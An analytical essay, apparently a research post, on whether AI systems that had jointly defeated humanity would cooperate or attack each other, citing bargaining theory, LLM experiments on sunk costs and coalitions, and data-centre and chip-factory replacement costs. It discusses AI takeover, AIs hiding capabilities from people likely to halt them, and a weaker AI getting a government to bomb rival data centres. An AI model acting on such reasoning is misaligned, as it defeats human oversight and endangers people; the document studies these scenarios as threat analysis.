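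Fearon points out that rational parties with the same information should agree on their chances of winning. He argues that they do not simply share what they know because each can get better terms by exaggerating its strength or its willingness to fight. AI systems might be able to inspect each other's code, whereas governments cannot inspect each other's intentions. But code would not show how many chips a partner had hidden, and a system that revealed its best plan of attack would help its partner prepare for it.

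### A stronger partner and a weaker one

A partnership can also become one-sided because one member stops needing the other. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models this for people and AI. In the model, the AI would end up with all the resources if bargaining failed, so it leaves humans a share only if it cares about them or they have leverage over it. Their leverage is the output it would lose without their help plus the damage they could do in a conflict. If it would lose 30 per cent of its output without them and they could destroy another 10 per cent, an AI that did not care about them would leave them at most 40 per cent.

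Mohseni writes about humans and AI, so applying this to two AI systems is an inference. Partners with different goals probably could not count on each other's care, so the weaker one would have to rely on leverage. To keep half of the resources, it would need leverage equal to half of what the stronger one could produce with all of them.

Such leverage may not last, because a fixed amount of damage matters less to a system as its output grows, and new technology can make a partner's help unnecessary. Mohseni notes that the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work. Members of a large coalition may have even less protection. If several can supply the same thing, they undercut one another, and none gets more than it would if bargaining broke down.

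Mohseni recommends that humans build devices to hold AI to future terms while they can still stop its development. A weaker AI partner could try the same, but the device would have to bind a system that might later be able to outthink it. The weaker AI would also have to notice in time that its partner was pulling ahead. In the model, a highly capable AI, whatever its goals, hides its abilities when it expects people to halt it if they find out and it has little to lose by hiding them. An AI that expected its partner to attack before it grew too strong would have a similar reason to hide its progress.

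Gatlen's 2025 reply to *AI 2027* raises a related problem about the joint successor in that scenario. Gatlen thinks the weaker Chinese system could not tell whether the stronger American one was deceiving it. The reply compares this to the economists' "lemon problem", in which buyers who cannot tell good used cars from bad ones will not pay full price for any of them. The weaker system would want better terms to make up for the risk, perhaps better than the stronger one would accept. The two would also have to work out how to combine their values before people became suspicious or somebody built a better system, and those values may be hard to separate from everything else each system has learned.

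The verification problem would affect other joint assets too, such as a chip factory that the stronger partner had designed. The problem is probably not hopeless, because checking is often easier than inventing. A weaker system might check a proof it could never have found. It might also insist on designs simple enough for it to understand, though that would mean giving up some of the benefit of a more capable partner.

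Gatlen thinks the weaker system has some leverage. It could get China to threaten American laboratories or bomb their data centres, which gives the stronger system a reason to negotiate. Much of this leverage would disappear once humanity was defeated, because no government would be left to persuade. The weaker system would then need weapons or essential assets of its own.

Gatlen proposes a lottery as an alternative to a joint successor. Suppose a war would have a 50 per cent chance of destroying both systems, a 40 per cent chance of being won by the stronger and a 10 per cent chance of being won by the weaker. They could instead agree to delete one at random, with an 80 per cent chance that the stronger survives and a 20 per cent chance that the weaker does, which would double each system's chance of survival. But the loser would have a strong reason to back out after the draw, and Gatlen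 concedes that no stronger third party could make it comply.

An 80–20 division of resources would give each system the same expected share as the lottery, and neither would have to accept its own deletion. But the lottery would leave the survivor with no rival to fear.

### Dividing the assets peacefully

The members of a coalition could also separate without fighting, each taking a copy of the shared code and part of the hardware. If they disagreed about what the sites were worth, one could divide them into two lists and let the other choose a list. They would lose the benefits of sharing but avoid the destruction of a war.

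A patient system might prefer a peaceful separation to staying. Suppose it would lose fifteen months of its own output by separating, as in the earlier example. If its future is worth 100 years of that output, it would lose 1.25 per cent of its future's value. Leaving is then worthwhile if staying would raise the chance of its partner destroying it by more than 1.25 percentage points, which is quite possible when the partner's agents run half of its data centres. If its future is worth only 5 years of output, staying would have to raise that chance by about 25 points to make leaving worthwhile. Patient systems, which shared assets are least able to deter from attacking, are therefore also the most willing to accept the loss from a peaceful separation.

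But separating also removes L from the attack calculation, because two systems that share nothing have no joint assets to lose in a war. Their peace then depends on how evenly matched they are and how destructive the war would be. The separation itself would also be risky, since one side might gain control of its half before the other does.

After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia and Ukraine both claimed its Black Sea Fleet. In 1997 they agreed to divide it. Ukraine sold most of its half to Russia, partly to pay off debts, and Russia leased the naval base at Sevastopol in Crimea. The deal used the kind of side payment that Fearon describes, and it avoided a war over the ships. In 2014 Russia seized Crimea and most of the Ukrainian ships there. A peaceful division can last for years and still leave the weaker side vulnerable if the stronger one changes its mind.

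### Experiments with AI agents

Nobody has tested these arguments on AI systems with stakes anywhere near this high, but some recent experiments with language models bear on parts of them. If these models stick with a failing course because of what they have already put into it, an AI coalition might last longer than the attack calculation implies.

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave OpenAI's o4-mini a business exercise that psychologists have used with people. The model invested $10 million in one of two divisions of a company, learned how that division had done over five years, and then split another $20 million between the two. People who chose a division that did badly tend to put more money into it. The model instead gave its chosen division an average of $4.65 million after bad results and $14.41 million after good ones. It gave slightly more, $5.18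 million, to a failing division that a predecessor had chosen.

Pairs of models behaved differently. When two models discussed the second investment as equals, they stuck with the failing division in 99.2 per cent of trials, compared with 46.2 per cent when one was in charge and the other only advised. If this held for more capable systems, a coalition of equals might be slow to give up a joint project that no longer served its members.

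The finding needs replicating before anyone relies on it. Barkett and colleagues tested pairs only after bad results, so their study can't compare this with what pairs do after good ones. Their averages are also inconsistent. They report that one division received 46 per cent of the money in one group and 99 per cent in the other, but only 49 per cent overall, which is impossible for two groups of almost equal size.

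Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested newer models on research tasks that required them to answer a question by searching a small collection of invented documents. In some runs, the model began with a record of ten unproductive searches, and in others with an equally long record of neutral searches. Eight of the nine models were less likely to change direction after the unproductive searches. The drop was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points for seven of them, and 63.5 points for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next.

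In people, the sunk-cost effect is strongest when they feel responsible for the original decision. Xiao and Yu found no clear difference between models told that the earlier work was their own and models told that another assistant had done it, so the models' behaviour may only resemble that effect. They may have taken ideas for what to search for next from the record of earlier work. An AI system that worked this way might continue a joint project because its notes were mostly about that project, and a fresh summary of the facts could be enough to make it stop.

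Other tests give conflicting evidence on whether models show a sunk-cost effect. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no effect in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B under any condition, while people in comparable studies are about 35 percentage points more likely to continue after investing. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) measured how long models persist with goals they would do better to abandon. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro resembled people, but the persistence of other models ranged from one extreme to the other. Sunk-cost behaviour therefore seems to depend on the model and the task, which makes it a poor basis for predicting what much more advanced systems would do.

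Experiments on groups of agents mostly examine how cooperation starts. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents competing for network capacity tended to cooperate when they had the opportunity, though the results depended on the model and its instructions. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* ran 2,400 trials with older models, which sorted themselves into groups that no member wanted to leave in 41.8 per cent of cases with ordinary instructions and in 73.2 per cent when the instructions led them step by step through comparing the groups. Agents may also fail to act on their alliances. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that agents who plotted together in writing often did not carry out the plot.

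*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) comes closer to the situation of victorious partners, because only one player can win. In each of 999 games, seven models talked in private and voted one another out over five rounds, and then the eliminated models chose the winner from the last two. Although the players had anonymous names, they were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own developer. This suggests that similar models may favour each other, perhaps because they argue in similar ways. Murphy does not measure how long alliances lasted, but the published records of the private conversations might make this possible.

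No published experiment appears to have tested whether a group of AI agents stays together after its shared task ends. Some evidence about people comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which allies can betray each other at any time. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (2015) reported that a friendship that had lasted two seasons of the game had a 35 per cent chance of ending, compared with 23 per cent for one that had lasted ten seasons or more. Cooperation may strengthen an alliance, or the weaker friendships may just have ended earlier.

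An experiment with AI agents could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could randomly choose some pairs to share a base that neither member could run alone, and give the other pairs separate bases. They could then remove the common enemy and count how many pairs in each group attacked, renegotiated or split up. Even a simple game like this would provide evidence about shared assets that the history of alliances cannot, because historians cannot assign headquarters to alliances at random.

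## How quickly chips, data centres and code can be replaced

In an experiment like that, the researchers would decide how much each pair lost by splitting up. For real data centres and chip factories, satellite images and company filings give rough figures. These figures come from human companies that can buy from the whole world economy, so they are a better guide to replacement costs today than to the costs two victorious AI systems would face.

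### Data centres and power

Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is one of the largest AI data centres in the world, and the record of its construction is unusually complete. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, an entry in the research group's public database, estimates the site's growth from satellite images, visible cooling equipment and company filings. It gives computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip.

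| Date | H100-equivalents | Power for computing equipment | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | None (land clearing begins) | None | – |
| October 2025 | 278,000 | 239 megawatts | $9.1 billion |
| April 2026 | 556,000 | 490 megawatts | $18.6 billion |
| June 2026 | 1,112,000 | 946 megawatts | $35.8 billion |
| February 2027 (projected) | 1,824,000 | 1,531 megawatts | $58.0 billion |

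SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX, went from clearing land to a first working cluster in under eight months, and to more than a million H100-equivalents in under sixteen. The build was fast, but slower than planned. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) projected that the site would reach a gigawatt of total power, including cooling, in February 2026. Total power is usually about 1.3 times the power of the computing equipment, so the site probably reached a gigawatt between April and June. At the other American sites in Epoch's database, reaching a gigawatt took or would take up to 3.6 years.

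A typical site costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing equipment. A partner that lost a building but not its chips would therefore keep about two-thirds of the investment. In Wallander's terms, the chips are more like aircraft carriers and the buildings more like naval bases. A partner could not easily build a replacement site in secret, because the cooling units are too large to hide.

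Control of the electricity supply can give leverage separate from control of the chips. SpaceXAI installed gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi, and Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted 59 of them in satellite images from May 2026. When a civil rights group asked a court to shut them down, the company replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them. Whoever controlled the turbines could therefore stop $35.8 billion worth of equipment.

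According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

### Chip factories and memory

SpaceXAI could build so quickly because others had already built the chip factories. C.C. Wei, chief executive of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, told investors that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full production, with "no shortcuts", according to the industry site SemiWiki.

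TSMC has built its own factories no faster. It announced its Arizona project in 2020, and the first factory there began commercial production in the last quarter of 2024, according to Focus Taiwan. The company put the cost of the first three Arizona factories at $65 billion. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the second was still waiting for its equipment in July 2026. A further TSMC plant, proposed for Texas at $22.6 billion, would not start production until 2031. Downing (2026) notes in *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* that $14 billion of the budget is for tools and equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of some of those tools, the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips.

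AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs* describes shortages of processors, memory, voltage regulators and cabling, and TSMC expects its own shortages to last through 2027. During a shortage, even a buyer with plenty of money may have to wait.

China is the closest real example of a builder cut off from the best suppliers, because the United States restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to Chinese companies. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest in the country. Cottier and Bye counted cooling units in satellite images to estimate the power of four buildings, then used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips would fill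 them. Their estimate is 81,000 H100-equivalents (90 per cent range 36,000 to 141,000), about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

The site also costs more and uses more electricity per unit of computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's cost at $6.4 billion and its power at 170 megawatts, or about $79,000 and 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with $32,000 and 0.85 kilowatts for Colossus 2. China has abundant energy and can put up buildings quickly, so the difference comes mainly from the chips.

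Memory is a large part of Huawei's problem. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and projects that the gap will narrow to 11 times in 2028. Even if Huawei then smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. The projection could be wrong, but the 2026 gap shows that a rich country with years of warning has been unable to replace this supply chain. An AI system that lost its partner's chip factories might do better, although it would have fewer outside suppliers.

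### Moving between chips and clouds

A partner that keeps some hardware may still have to make its software run on a different kind of chip. Any large enough machine can store a model's weights, but it is harder to adapt the code that turns the model's arithmetic into instructions for a particular chip, divides the work among thousands of chips and manages their memory. Most developers have written that code for Nvidia's chips.

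In October 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software that runs its models for users. It supports both Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). On 1 December DeepSeek added the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, which already handle a large volume of live traffic.

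DeepSeek also published measurements from two hours of that traffic. *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (Faisal, 2026) reports that requests averaged about 98,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and that the median user waited 277 milliseconds for a reply to begin. That is fast enough for a commercial service, but the speed depended on repetitive requests. *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (凤凰网, 2026, in Chinese) adds that 97.2 per cent of the input matched text the system had already processed and stored. Each chip could take in about 930,000 tokens a second including that stored text, but only about 26,000 excluding it.

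The release shows that a company can switch to another chip family to run a model, but not how many engineers the switch took. Switching is harder for training. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer to train on Western chips for at least the next few years.

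Changing cloud providers is easier when the new provider uses the same kind of chip, and contracts and spare capacity then matter more than engineering. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019 and loosened the arrangement in stages. In 2026 it gave up its exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products (Malik, 2026, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*). By October, Google's cloud was offering them too, so all three of the largest American clouds had them (Slashdot, 2026, *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms*). Rivals could offer the models within months of the exclusive licence ending, so the licence had probably been a bigger obstacle than the technology.

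Computing capacity is harder to find. In June 2026 Microsoft, which runs the world's second-largest cloud, had to ask its rival Amazon for extra computing power for its code-hosting service, GitHub. Hale (2026), in *Microsoft forced to turn to AWS to boost GitHub cloud capacity*, attributes this to a surge in demand that strained GitHub's move to Microsoft's own cloud.

The shortage has also pushed competitors into partnerships. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). SpaceX now rents computing power to Anthropic and Google, although all three develop competing models. Anthropic also rents from Amazon and Google, so it could move work to another supplier if one raised its prices, though perhaps not all of it at once.

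Companies in such partnerships can separate quickly. After SpaceX bought Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, OpenAI announced on 28 August 2026 that it would stop supplying Cursor with its models and proposed 12 November as the last day. According to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, this was the longest notice the contract allowed, and OpenAI did not trust SpaceX to keep to its terms. The notice of about eleven weeks was much shorter than the year that France gave its allies, and OpenAI did not have to move any machines.

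Partners in a joint building project can also cancel the next stage and keep what they have already built. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* reports that OpenAI pulled out of a planned expansion of its data centre at Abilene, Texas. The wider $500 billion building programme continued.

### Rewriting code and running it

AI agents have already made software much cheaper to replace. The best published measurements come from companies changing their own code. *Migrating Code at Scale with LLMs at Google* (Ziftci et al., 2025) describes 39 migrations that three developers carried out over twelve months. A language model wrote about 74 per cent of the code changes, and the developers estimated that the work took half as long as earlier manual migrations. The time saved was smaller than the model's share of the writing because people still had to check the changes.

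Airbnb reported a larger saving in 2025. It used a language model to move nearly 3,500 test files from one testing tool to another in six weeks, a job it had expected to take engineers a year and a half. The model converted three-quarters of the files in the first four hours, and engineers finished the last 3 per cent partly by hand.

Agents can also write a large program from scratch. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into a chip's instructions, in about two weeks for just under $20,000 in usage fees. The 100,000-line compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system for three families of processor, but the programs it produced ran more slowly than those from GCC, the standard free compiler.

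None of these results comes from a controlled comparison, and all three tasks had automatic tests that showed the model when it had made a mistake. Joint software would be harder to replace if it had no tests and only a departing partner understood it. But newer models are considerably stronger than the ones that produced these results, so the cost has probably fallen further.

Copying software is even easier than rewriting it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transmit in under fifteen minutes. But to run the model at normal speed, its new owner has to keep all the weights in fast memory, which takes at least six chips with 192 gigabytes each.

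Running an AI model for many users takes far more hardware than running it for a few. Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and roughly half of its compute that year went on serving around a billion people. At Colossus 2's cost per unit, that half would cost about $28 billion to replace. Hardware also limits, on a smaller scale, who can use DeepSeek's code for Huawei chips. The code's licence lets anyone copy it, but Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips worldwide, so a company in Brazil could download the code and still have no chips to run it on.

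### Lock-in now and with more capable AI

The table gives a judgement for each of the main assets an AI coalition might share. The middle column is based on the evidence from 2025 and 2026, and the last column is extrapolation.

| Asset | Lock-in today | What more capable AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories, their tools and memory supply | Strong: three to five years to replace a factory, with few suppliers | Weaker if AI speeds up construction and toolmaking, but probably still the strongest tie |
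| Data centres and power | Moderate: one to four years, if chips are available | Weaker if robots build faster, stronger if sites keep growing |
| Software written for one kind of chip | Weak for running models, moderate for training them | Much weaker, since agents could rewrite it |
| Place on a particular cloud | Weak in engineering terms, moderate while capacity is short | Depends mainly on how much spare hardware exists |
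| Other code and model weights | Very weak: a partner can copy them | Weaker still, unless joint software outgrows what one partner can check |

Faster building may not make a partner easier to leave, because whoever keeps the shared site also grows faster. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Suppose one partner keeps the site and stays on that trend, while the other takes fifteen and a half months to rebuild what it lost, as long as Colossus 2 took. By then the first partner's largest site would have between four and five times the computing capacity of the second's.

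If AI made both building and growth twice as fast, rebuilding would take less than eight months, but the gap at the end would be the same. More capable AI would weaken this tie only if it sped up replacement more than growth. It could instead speed up growth more than replacement, because larger projects tend to take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that AI developers once needed only to rent a few machines, then had to negotiate for tens of thousands of chips, and now need new data centres and more chip factories. A coalition that had built on that scale would have more to replace after a split.

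Even the strongest of these ties looks too weak to deter a patient system from attacking. Building a chip factory and bringing it to full production can take five years. Losing all its output for that long would easily deter an impatient system with a 70 per cent chance of winning, since losing about eight months' output would be enough, but deterring the patient one would take a loss of thirteen years' output.
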